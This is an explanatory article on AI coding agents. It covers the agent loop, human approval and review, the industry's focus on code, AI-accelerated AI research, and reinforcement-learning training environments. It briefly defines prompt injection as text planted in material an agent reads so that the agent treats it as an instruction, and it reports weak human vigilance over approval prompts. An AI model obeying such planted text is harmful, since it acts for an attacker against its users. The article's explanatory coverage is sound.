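# AI Coding Agents: Why Frontier Developers Focus on Them, and What They Mean for Software and Security

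## What a coding agent is and how it works through a task

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task in a loop, reading files, editing code, running commands and acting on the results, with little human help between steps. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. People use coding agents to fix bugs, add features, and test and deploy programs. Since 2025, the leading AI companies have put much of their effort into these systems. Coding agents also matter for computer security, because the ability to find flaws in a program helps both defenders and attackers.

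### The model, the harness and the code

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text. It takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Source code, the written instructions that make up a program, is also text, so a language model can write it. The model cannot open a file or start a program on its own. It needs a harness, an ordinary program around the model that gives it a set of tools, carries out its requests and controls what text it receives. Each tool is one kind of action, such as reading a file, changing a file, running a command or searching the web. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide for users, divides the resulting work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and notes that the three overlap in practice.

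Software teams keep each program's files, and the history of changes to them, in a repository. A test is a small piece of code that runs part of the program and checks the result. Engineers rerun the tests after a change to find out whether it broke anything that used to work. To change the program, an engineer usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before they merge it into the main version.

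A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of the flaw, and a patch is a code change that removes it. Suppose a snack machine returns the coin but still drops the chocolate if the customer presses the refund button at the right moment. The faulty timing is the vulnerability, pressing the button at that moment is the exploit, and the manufacturer's corrected software is the patch.

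### A bug report from start to finish

Imagine a town library whose website charges 20p for each day a book is late. A borrower complains of being fined 20p for a book returned on the day it was due. The site's engineer starts a coding agent in the site's repository, pastes in the complaint, and asks for a fix and a pull request.

The harness first puts together a prompt, the text that the model will work from. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what OpenAI's harness puts in it: general instructions, a description of each tool, rules about which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder's name and, last, the user's message. The prompt contains none of the library's code, so the model has to find it.

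*Searching.* The model receives the prompt and outputs a request to search all the files for the word "fine". The harness runs the search and adds the results to the end of the prompt. The model receives this longer prompt and outputs a request for the two files most likely to be relevant, which the harness also adds. One file multiplies 20p by a number of days. The other calculates that number and counts the due date itself as a day late.

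*Reproducing the fault.* So far the agent has found only a plausible cause. The model next outputs a few lines of code that enter a loan due and returned on 5 March, with a request to run them. The harness runs the code and returns the result, a fine of 20p. The agent can now reproduce the borrower's fine at will, so it can check whether a repair works.

*Editing.* The model outputs the file name, the line to replace and a new line that doesn't count the due date. The harness saves a copy of the old file, makes the change and confirms it.

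*Testing.* The model outputs commands to rerun the 5 March example and the project's full set of tests, and the harness runs both. The fine is now zero, but one of the 212 tests fails because the email that borrowers should get on the day a book is due now goes out a day late.

*Trying again.* The failure message is now part of the prompt. The model requests a search for other code that uses the count of late days, and the harness returns the code that sends reminder emails. That code worked around the miscount by sending the email when the count reached one. The model outputs a second edit that makes the email go out at zero, and a new test for books returned on the due date. The harness applies both and runs all the tests again, and all 213 pass.

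*Submitting.* The model outputs the commands that record the change and open a pull request, along with a short explanation for the reviewer, and the harness runs the commands. The model then writes a message to the engineer without a tool request. In both Codex and Claude Code, the run ends there because the harness has nothing left to carry out, and control returns to the engineer.

Agents typically follow this order, though the harness does not prescribe it. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) logged the actions of an early research agent and found that its successful runs all began by searching for the fault or writing code to reproduce it. From about the fifth step onwards, the most common actions were editing and running code. Today's models learned much of this habit through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and its developers adjust it towards the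 attempts that score well. Smaller jobs take fewer steps. In an example from Anthropic, the agent fixes three failing tests in four passes through the loop: it runs the tests, reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, then reports.

The model keeps no memory between steps, so in Codex, as Bolin explains, the harness sends the entire record again each time. If each step adds *k* tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), then over *n* steps the harness sends *k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. At 1,000 tokens a step, ten steps come to 55,000 tokens and a hundred steps to about five million. Because the harness only adds to the end of the record, OpenAI's servers can reuse their earlier computation for the unchanged part, which keeps the computation needed to run the model roughly proportional to the length of the record.

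A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the record approaches that limit, the harness replaces it with a summary. The summary loses detail, and Anthropic warns users that instructions from early in the conversation can get lost. A rule such as "leave the payment code alone" is therefore safer in the project's file of standing instructions, which the harness includes with every request.

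### Where a person can step in

The library's engineer could have intervened at almost any point. She could have asked for a plan first, in a mode where the agent explores the code but changes nothing. She could have capped the run's steps or spending. While the agent worked, she could have stopped it with a keystroke or typed a correction that the model would receive after the current action finished. She could also have set the harness to ask her before each edit or command. When a user refuses an action, the harness returns the refusal to the model as the tool's result, and according to Anthropic the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed. Afterwards she could have restored the saved files, but that would not recall an email or bring back records deleted from a remote database.

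Approving each action and reviewing the finished change protect against different problems. When the agent asks for approval, the person sees one command and judges its immediate effects, such as whether it will delete something or send something out. That reveals little about whether the whole repair is right. The pull request shows the reviewer the whole change, and they might notice that a third part of the site uses the same count and has no test, or that the library owes some borrowers a refund. But this review comes too late to prevent damage along the way. The pull request could look perfect even if the agent had wiped the loan records while testing.

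People also review plans much more carefully than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans they are shown. Most single actions are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but an experiment in the same article is stronger evidence of it. A research firm had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task and, once in each session, replaced the text of an approval question with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more questions. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most such questions with an automated check, and the testers were not guarding their own projects, so the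 exact rates may not carry over to ordinary work. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect when people answer the same question dozens of times.

At Anthropic, people have moved from approving each action to reviewing finished changes, and some changes get no human review. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told the programmer and writer Simon Willison that in early 2025 she read every approval question closely and often said no. By July 2026, according to Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, almost everyone at the company let the automated check decide. A named engineer must still approve every pull request for the most critical parts of Claude Code, but an automated reviewer does the whole review for the outer layers. The team spent more than six months preparing the reviewer for this role, comparing its findings with those of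 people and adding to its tests the changes that caused each incident.

Most users still decide what the agent should build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The agent took around ten actions per instruction, and sometimes more than a hundred. A language model classified the decisions by reading the transcripts. The study left out runs with no person present, so the figures describe the more closely supervised part of the work. Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*,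 an account of an earlier Anthropic study.

In "vibe coding", a looser practice, the user describes a program in ordinary language, accepts whatever code the model produces without reading it, and pastes any error message back in until the program seems to work. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in February 2025 and called the practice "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". Many people now use the term for any programming with AI, which blurs a useful distinction between vibe coding and supervised use, where someone reads the change, understands why it works and takes responsibility for it. The same software can be used either way. If the library's engineer merges the pull request unread because the fine now comes out as zero, she is vibe coding. Anthropic's automated review of its outer layers falls between the two, since no person reads those changes but they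 still go through a good deal of checking.

### From code completion to teams of agents

The AI coding tools of 2021 had no loop. In June of that year GitHub (2021), a company that hosts repositories, released a preview of Copilot, which suggested whole lines or functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) as the programmer typed. Copilot ran on Codex, an OpenAI model much simpler than today's agent of the same name. According to OpenAI (2021), the model could take in about 14 kilobytes of Python code, or a few hundred lines, far less than most repositories hold.

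Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested a version of this model on 164 short problems, each asking for one function that matched a written description. They judged the answers by running tests, because comparing them with a reference solution could mark correct programs as wrong just for being written differently. The model solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier general model, solved none. With a hundred attempts per problem, it solved 70.2% at least once. The researchers offered repeated sampling as a rough imitation of how programmers work through successive attempts and fixes. Unlike a programmer, the model started each attempt from scratch and never received the test results.

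SWE-agent, from Princeton University, supplied that missing feedback in 2024. Yang and colleagues believed it was the first agent to handle software engineering tasks from end to end. They tested it on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from twelve Python projects. Using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as its model, the agent solved 12.5%. The same model solved 1.3% when it was given the files that looked relevant and had to write the change in one go. Some of the gain came from the design of the harness. On a subset of 300 problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with tools designed for the model. Small changes to those tools lowered the score. Showing the model whole files instead of 100 lines at a time cut it to 12.7%, and removing a check that rejected badly formed edits cut it to 15%.

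Commercial agents followed in 2025. Claude Code appeared in February as a minor item in the launch of a new model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI released a Codex agent for the user's own computer on 16 April, and on 16 May a second one that runs on OpenAI's servers and can work on many tasks in parallel. As the models improved, they needed less help from the harness. Willison reports that by July 2026 the Claude Code team had replaced its special search tools with ordinary commands and, for its newest models, had cut the standing instructions by 80%. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026), which describes a model built for agentic coding, argues that writing valid code is no longer enough and that the model must also find its way around a repository, plan over many steps and verify its work.

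In 2026 agents increasingly direct other agents. A main agent writes instructions for several subagents. Each subagent usually starts with an empty record, does its part and returns a summary, which keeps the main agent's record short. People also run several independent agents at once, each in a separate working copy of the repository so that their edits do not collide. Some agents now start work without an instruction. Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in mid-2026, runs in a team's chat and can watch for bug reports, write a fix for each and alert the engineer who last worked on that code. In July it was producing 65% of the pull requests merged by Anthropic's product engineers. At the library, such an agent could have started work as soon as the borrower's complaint arrived. It would also have been taking in text from strangers that no one had read first, which makes prompt injection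 possible. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

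## Why the AI companies concentrated on code

AI companies say they concentrate on code mainly because customers pay for it, programs can check the results, and better coding speeds up AI research. It probably also helped that engineers take up new tools quickly, and that AI companies employ many who can be the first users. These reasons reinforce each other. For example, revenue from coding agents pays for the computing power needed to train the next models. The evidence is uneven, though, and much of it comes from companies that sell coding agents.

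### Customers pay for it

The most detailed public accounts are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and added its third-quarter results a week later. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), revenue from July to September was $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%.

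Anthropic attributed the growth to higher usage, and coding agents use models heavily. A short question to a chatbot might use a few hundred tokens, while an agent's hundred-step repair can use about five million. Where customers pay by the token, one long repair can bring in far more revenue than a day of ordinary conversation, even with a discount for text that the company's servers have already processed.

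According to Anthropic's IPO filing, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, Claude Enterprise users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average, while 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000. At $75 a month, it would take more than 110 people to spend $100,000 in a year. This suggests that programmers, and firms that build their own products on Anthropic's models, account for much of the larger bills, but it doesn't prove it, since a big company can easily have thousands of office workers using Claude.

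The revenue totals cover the whole company, so they don't show how much Claude Code earns. Even a separate figure for Claude Code would leave out some of Anthropic's coding revenue, because other firms pay through its developer platform to use its models in their own coding tools.

Anthropic's growth rate doesn't show that code was responsible, either. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*) that revenue went from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. Claude Code came out in February 2025, so revenue had already grown tenfold in the year before it existed. Programmers may have contributed to that earlier growth through other companies' tools, but the figures don't show whether they did.

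The evidence of demand is also clearer than the evidence of profit. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to the high price of computing power bought on short-term contracts, and also cited $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, which Nolan reads as a possible sign of competition. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. To cover that spending, it needs customers who use its models all day, and software engineers are among the few who already do.

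### Programs can check the results

Unlike an essay, a program can be checked with automated tests. After a model changes the code, the tests can return a pass or a fail, often within seconds and without a person reading anything. Developers can use that result as a training score, and a model can try the same task thousands of times.

Amodei's forecasts depend heavily on whether a machine can verify the work. He told Patel that he was very confident about tasks that can be verified this way, and expected models to do coding from start to finish within one or two years. He had some doubt about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a basic scientific discovery or writing a novel, but was nearly certain that models would eventually be able to do it too.

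Patel thought the emphasis on checking was revealing, because if training on checkable tasks really gave models general skills, it shouldn't matter so much which tasks a machine can check. Amodei replied that Anthropic already saw substantial improvement carry over from checkable tasks to others. He compared reinforcement learning with the early days of language models, which learned little of general use until they were trained on a broader collection of texts. Developers had started with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and were now adding many other tasks. If skills do carry over, training on code is a convenient way to prepare models for office work in general, and if they don't, the companies have built models that are very good only at the kinds of tasks they were trained on.

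Existing demand, as well as easy checking, helps explain why the companies chose code. A machine can check answers to competition mathematics problems just as easily, but few businesses pay for those answers, while most large ones already pay people to write software.

Patel also pointed out in the same interview that software has an advantage because much of what a new engineer has to learn is already written in the repository. His video editors, by contrast, spend months learning his tastes and his audience's, most of which nobody writes down. Amodei largely agreed, saying that the model reads the code and learns within a single session what might take a new employee six months. The agent in the library example benefited from this when it found the odd workaround in the reminder emails just by searching the files.

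The advantage of machine checking shrinks as tasks grow. Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and nobody can write a full set in advance for "find out why the network slows down". Anthropic measures success on open-ended tasks by having another copy of Claude read the session and judge whether the agent clearly succeeded without correction. By that measure, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The increase is large, but it is based on a model's judgment rather than test results.

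### Engineers try new tools early

Amodei said individual developers and start-ups adopt a product like Claude Code many months before large companies do. A developer can install it in minutes. In a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it first, and executives have to justify the cost to people further from the technology. Even so, he said, banks and drug companies were adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new software.

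Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that Anthropic released in January 2026, complicates this explanation. According to the S-1, it spread faster than Claude Code had at the same age, so people other than engineers will also adopt an agent quickly. But Cowork had some advantage because it came out eleven months after Claude Code, when Anthropic had far more customers and many of them had already heard what agents could do. Engineers may have mattered most at the start, when users had to put up with an unreliable product.

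The AI companies could also supply those first users themselves, whereas a company that builds a tool for accountants has to find accountants to try it. An engineer at Anthropic who notices a fault in Claude Code can report it to colleagues the same day, and is well qualified to judge whether the code it writes is good.

But using one's own product is a poor way to measure its benefit. Patel reminded Amodei of an experiment in which experienced developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them about 20% less productive. Amodei answered that the benefit at Anthropic was "really unambiguous", because the company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself and saw the results in each new model. That is a reasonable argument for a large effect, but it doesn't show whether the speedup is 20% or 200%.

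### Better coding speeds up AI research

Much of AI research is programming. Researchers write code to train a model, run experiments, look for the cause when something breaks, and try again. A coding agent can do much of this work, so a better agent should help its makers build the next one sooner. If AI systems could eventually design and train their own successors without people, that would be recursive self-improvement.

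Anthropic has made recursive self-improvement part of its case to investors. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who read the company's filing closely, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that achieving it, or "closing the loop", is the core of the business plan. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

The fullest public evidence is in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by the Anthropic Institute, a research group within Anthropic. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's release. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The typical engineer's daily output had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and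 rose faster in 2026, when models began working alone for longer.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same small research task. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that nobody should expect real training runs to speed up 52 times. Comparing the models with each other and with a person on the same task is more informative, although the person's result covers only a single working day and they might do much better in a month.

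In that task, people choose the goal and the score in advance. Anthropic also tried to test how well models choose a direction. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the models' answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%. But in another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

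A larger experiment shows the same division of labour. Anthropic asked a group of agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and designed the scoring, while the agents proposed hypotheses, ran tests and shared findings. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. However, the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

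### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker guide. Patel pointed out that compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, have written all the code that computers execute for decades, yet no one concludes that compilers do all the engineering. Amodei agreed and called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion".

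The bigger problem is that coding is only part of the work. If coding takes up a fraction *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster, by Amdahl's law. If coding was half the work and becomes eight times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of about 1.8. If coding became instant, the factor would still be only 2. Anthropic's engineers have already run into this limit and now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

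By the same reasoning, an engineer who used to spend half the week coding and half deciding what to try and studying the results could get through at most twice as many ideas if coding became instant. Those ideas would need twice as much code. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used a model with this kind of ceiling to interpret Anthropic's figure, though he noted that colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. For the ceiling to be eightfold, coding would have had to fill seven-eighths of the week. If it filled less, each idea must now come with more code, or much of the code must serve purposes that were not worth an engineer's time before.

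Anthropic's examples support the second explanation. Its staff use Claude to build exploratory tools and to do clean-up work they had long put off. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Customers presumably benefited, but nobody was going to do that work otherwise, so the estimate doesn't mean that AI research advanced by four years.

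People's estimates of their own output are lower than the code count. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) also urges great caution with this estimate and with its own survey's estimate of about twice as much. In a separate review, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing.

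Estimates for the whole company are lower still. In February 2026 Amodei guessed that coding models gave a total speedup of 15–20%, up from about 5% six months before. Patel asked why, if the gains were so large, the leading companies kept trading places every few months instead of the one with the best coding model pulling ahead. Amodei answered that a 5% gain was too small to notice and that the advantage had only just begun to grow. He added that Anthropic could not fully prevent competitors from using its models in their own work.

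By autumn the estimates had risen sharply. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which its staff produced during eleven weeks inside the company, concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. With models from all developers included, the score rose 1.4 times as fast.

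A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger speedup for the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates the size of that speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, which need computing power. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing power count equally, so the rate of improvement is proportional to √(labour × experimental computing power). If the computing power stays the same, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times because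 researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

This calculation reconciles the large figures from staff with the smaller figure for overall progress, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the doubling. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The score may also favour the kind of work Anthropic concentrates on. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd suspects that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's original, though he found no clear explanation of the difference.

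The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar amount in late 2025, perhaps because the company was getting the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year later. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about what has sustained it since. The evidence on that point is among the material that Anthropic removed.

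### What OpenAI's training data add

In November 2026, OpenAI released figures that don't depend on counting code or asking staff. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better for both. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. At a probability of one quarter, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4.

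In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the results for 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula above, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

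Coding agents could produce such a break by speeding up research, but so could a backlog of earlier research. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed the pretraining problem and then applied two years of ordinary human research, the trend would break at exactly that point. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that METR should have considered it, and the published data can't rule it out.

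The measurement has weaknesses too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. The code sample is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, pointed out when he published the company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The omission matters a great deal for coding agents. By Mowshowitz's reading, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, though they came out almost three years apart. Coding agents went from research projects to commercial products in that time, so loss missed most of the progress that made them useful.

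According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers noted on 5 December that OpenAI's loss had broken its trend while two broader measures of capability had not. To explain the difference, they hypothesized that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. For now, the loss data are good evidence that pretraining at OpenAI improved much faster from early 2026, but weak evidence that coding agents were the cause.

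### Strategy or hindsight

Amodei's account suggests that the companies didn't plan their focus on code from the start, even though the reasons above fit together neatly. When Patel asked what had changed most since they had last spoken three years earlier, Amodei said that progress in general had gone about as he expected, but "I don't know that I would've predicted the specific direction of code." The quiet launch of Claude Code also doesn't look like the start of such a plan.

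Parts of the strategy are older, though. OpenAI was training a model for code in 2021, four years before its current agent. In 2017, Amodei wrote a document arguing that AI progress depends on a few ingredients, including computing power, broad data and a goal that training can pursue at ever larger scale. Passing tests is such a goal, which made code a good candidate under this theory, but mathematics and games were equally good ones, and the theory had nothing to do with what customers would buy.

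The other large companies committed more to coding agents after the products had begun to sell. During 2026 OpenAI shifted its efforts towards Codex and business users. In September it published an account of how coding agents were changing its researchers' daily work (Willison, 2026). The Information reported on a 2026 memo from Google co-founder Sergey Brin and on a Google DeepMind team devoted to coding. In China, Kuaishou, best known for short videos, has built the KAT-Coder models specifically for agentic coding.

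This convergence is weaker evidence for the stated reasons than it looks. Each company had the same opportunity to earn money and speed up its research, but each could also see its competitors doing well and had good cause to follow them. Rivalry alone could explain much of what happened in 2026, but it explains less of what Anthropic did in 2025, when the commercial success of coding agents was still uncertain. Most likely, the companies had good technical reasons to try code among other things, found that it worked and sold better than they had expected, and then built their strategies around it. They also hoped to automate AI research, which gave them another reason to continue, and by October 2026 Anthropic was presenting this to investors as a plan.

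## How models are trained to write and run code

Developers usually train a coding model in three stages. They first pretrain it on text and code, then fine-tune it to imitate example attempts at software tasks. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model works on tasks in a real software environment, and its attempts are scored by tests.

The leading closed developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publish little about how they train models to write and run code. Patel pointed out to Amodei that there were once public curves relating computing power to pretraining results, but that no such curve is publicly known for reinforcement learning. Amodei said that Anthropic sees the same steady gains from longer training on many kinds of tasks, but he gave no figures. Most of the public detail therefore comes from developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can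 download, and many of these developers are Chinese. The closed companies may use similar methods, but outsiders can't check.

### Text first, then example attempts

*GLM-5* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes every stage of training for one large open-weight model. The developers first trained the model on trillions of tokens of web pages, books, papers and code. In the next phase, which they call mid-training, they used material closer to an agent's work. They collected about ten million pairs of a reported issue and the pull request that dealt with it, and combined each pair with the relevant source files into one long text. Learning to predict these texts teaches the model something about which code changes follow which issues. The developers also lengthened the context window in steps, from 4,000 tokens to 200,000, so that the model could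 take in many files at once.

Fine-tuning uses the same next-token prediction, but on records of whole attempts, including the task, the tool requests, the results and the final change. Other models usually produce these records. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a small open-weight model of the same name from the chip maker NVIDIA. The fine-tuning data combined 125,000 samples of agents at work with 389,000 simpler exercises, such as finding the faulty file or writing a test. In a preliminary trial, including the exercises raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt from 48.9% to 49.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people have checked.

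A model that imitates records will also imitate the mistakes in them. GLM-5's developers left wrong steps in the records but excluded them from the loss, so the model could learn how to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. KAT-Coder-V2.5's developers went further and repaired failed attempts. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, in many failures the model finds the right part of the code but overlooks one decisive detail. The developers gave the model hints about what to inspect, without revealing the solution, and it passed about 20% of the time on tasks it had never passed before. Because a model in ordinary use gets no hints, they had the model write a new attempt that reached the same fix without the hints, and trained on that version.

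### How an old bug becomes a training task

To train a model with reinforcement learning, developers need a task, the software to run it and a verifiable reward, which is a score that a program can compute. They call this combination an environment. They don't need a worked example for each task, and they can build many environments from the history of open-source software.

The library's late-fine bug would make a good training task. A developer would restore the code as it was before the repair, give the model the borrower's complaint, and hide the new test for books returned on the due date. Developers call this a fail-to-pass test because it fails on the old code and passes once the accepted fix is in place. The 212 older tests are pass-to-pass tests, which pass before and after the fix. A model that corrected the fine but caused reminder emails to go out a day late would pass the hidden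 test but fail one of the older ones, so it would score zero.

GLM-5's developers automated this process. They collected real issues and their pull requests, filtered out the poor ones with fixed rules and a language model, and sorted the rest into bug fixes, new features and other types. They then used software to work out how to install each project and run its tests. A language model wrote code to read the test output, so the pipeline could identify the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. This produced more than 10,000 environments from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages. The developers also had agents invent thousands of command-line tasks, each with a test script.

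Old bug reports are unreliable instructions because many are vague and some don't match the change the project finally accepted. The KAT-Coder team therefore had a model rewrite each report from the accepted change and its tests. The team also deleted the repository's history, where a model could otherwise look up the answer. Getting the old software to run was also hard. The team's pipeline built only 16.5% of environments successfully at first, and 57.2% once it could reuse installation recipes that had worked elsewhere. That was enough to produce over 100,000 environments in 12 languages.

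These environments are expensive to build. *Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites another project that spent about $891,000 on 45,320 of them, or roughly $20 each. Its own method, developed at Microsoft Research, undoes an old fix in a current version of the software, which already runs, so the old version doesn't have to be rebuilt. Sometimes reversing the original change is enough. Otherwise a program looks for the matching block of code, and if that fails, an agent rewrites the current code so that the old fault returns. The tests must pass on the current version, fail once the fault is back and pass again after the repair. Of 1,130 past changes, 900 became usable tasks, and 615 of those needed the agent. Several tasks can share one working version, which cut setup time by 58% and storage by 71%, although total spending fell by only 11%.

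*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Xiaomi and several universities, builds tasks without bug reports. An agent chooses a working feature in a project, deletes its core and writes a description of what the feature should do. It then runs the original code to record the correct results and builds tests from them. The tests must fail in two fresh copies of the project without the feature and pass in four copies with the original code restored. Another agent searches for leftovers that would let a model recover the deleted code. Finally, a strong model tries each task several times, and only tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails are kept.

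This left 5,545 tasks in 23 languages. To test whether the checking was worthwhile, Ye and colleagues also trained the same model on about 8,000 tasks that hadn't gone through most of it. Training on a random 3,000 of the checked tasks gave better results on all three evaluations they compared. Adding more checked tasks also helped, but a developer can't make up for unreliable scoring just by adding tasks.

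### Scoring attempts against each other

A pass on a task that the model nearly always passes should change the model less than a pass on one it usually fails. Many open reports handle this with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model makes a group of rollouts (complete attempts) at the same task, and the training program compares each one with the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

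Here *r*ᵢ is the reward of rollout *i*, mean(*r*) is the group's average reward, std(*r*) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards (how widely they vary), and *A*ᵢ is the rollout's advantage. Training makes the tokens that the model produced in a rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It doesn't apply this adjustment to tool results, because the model didn't write them.

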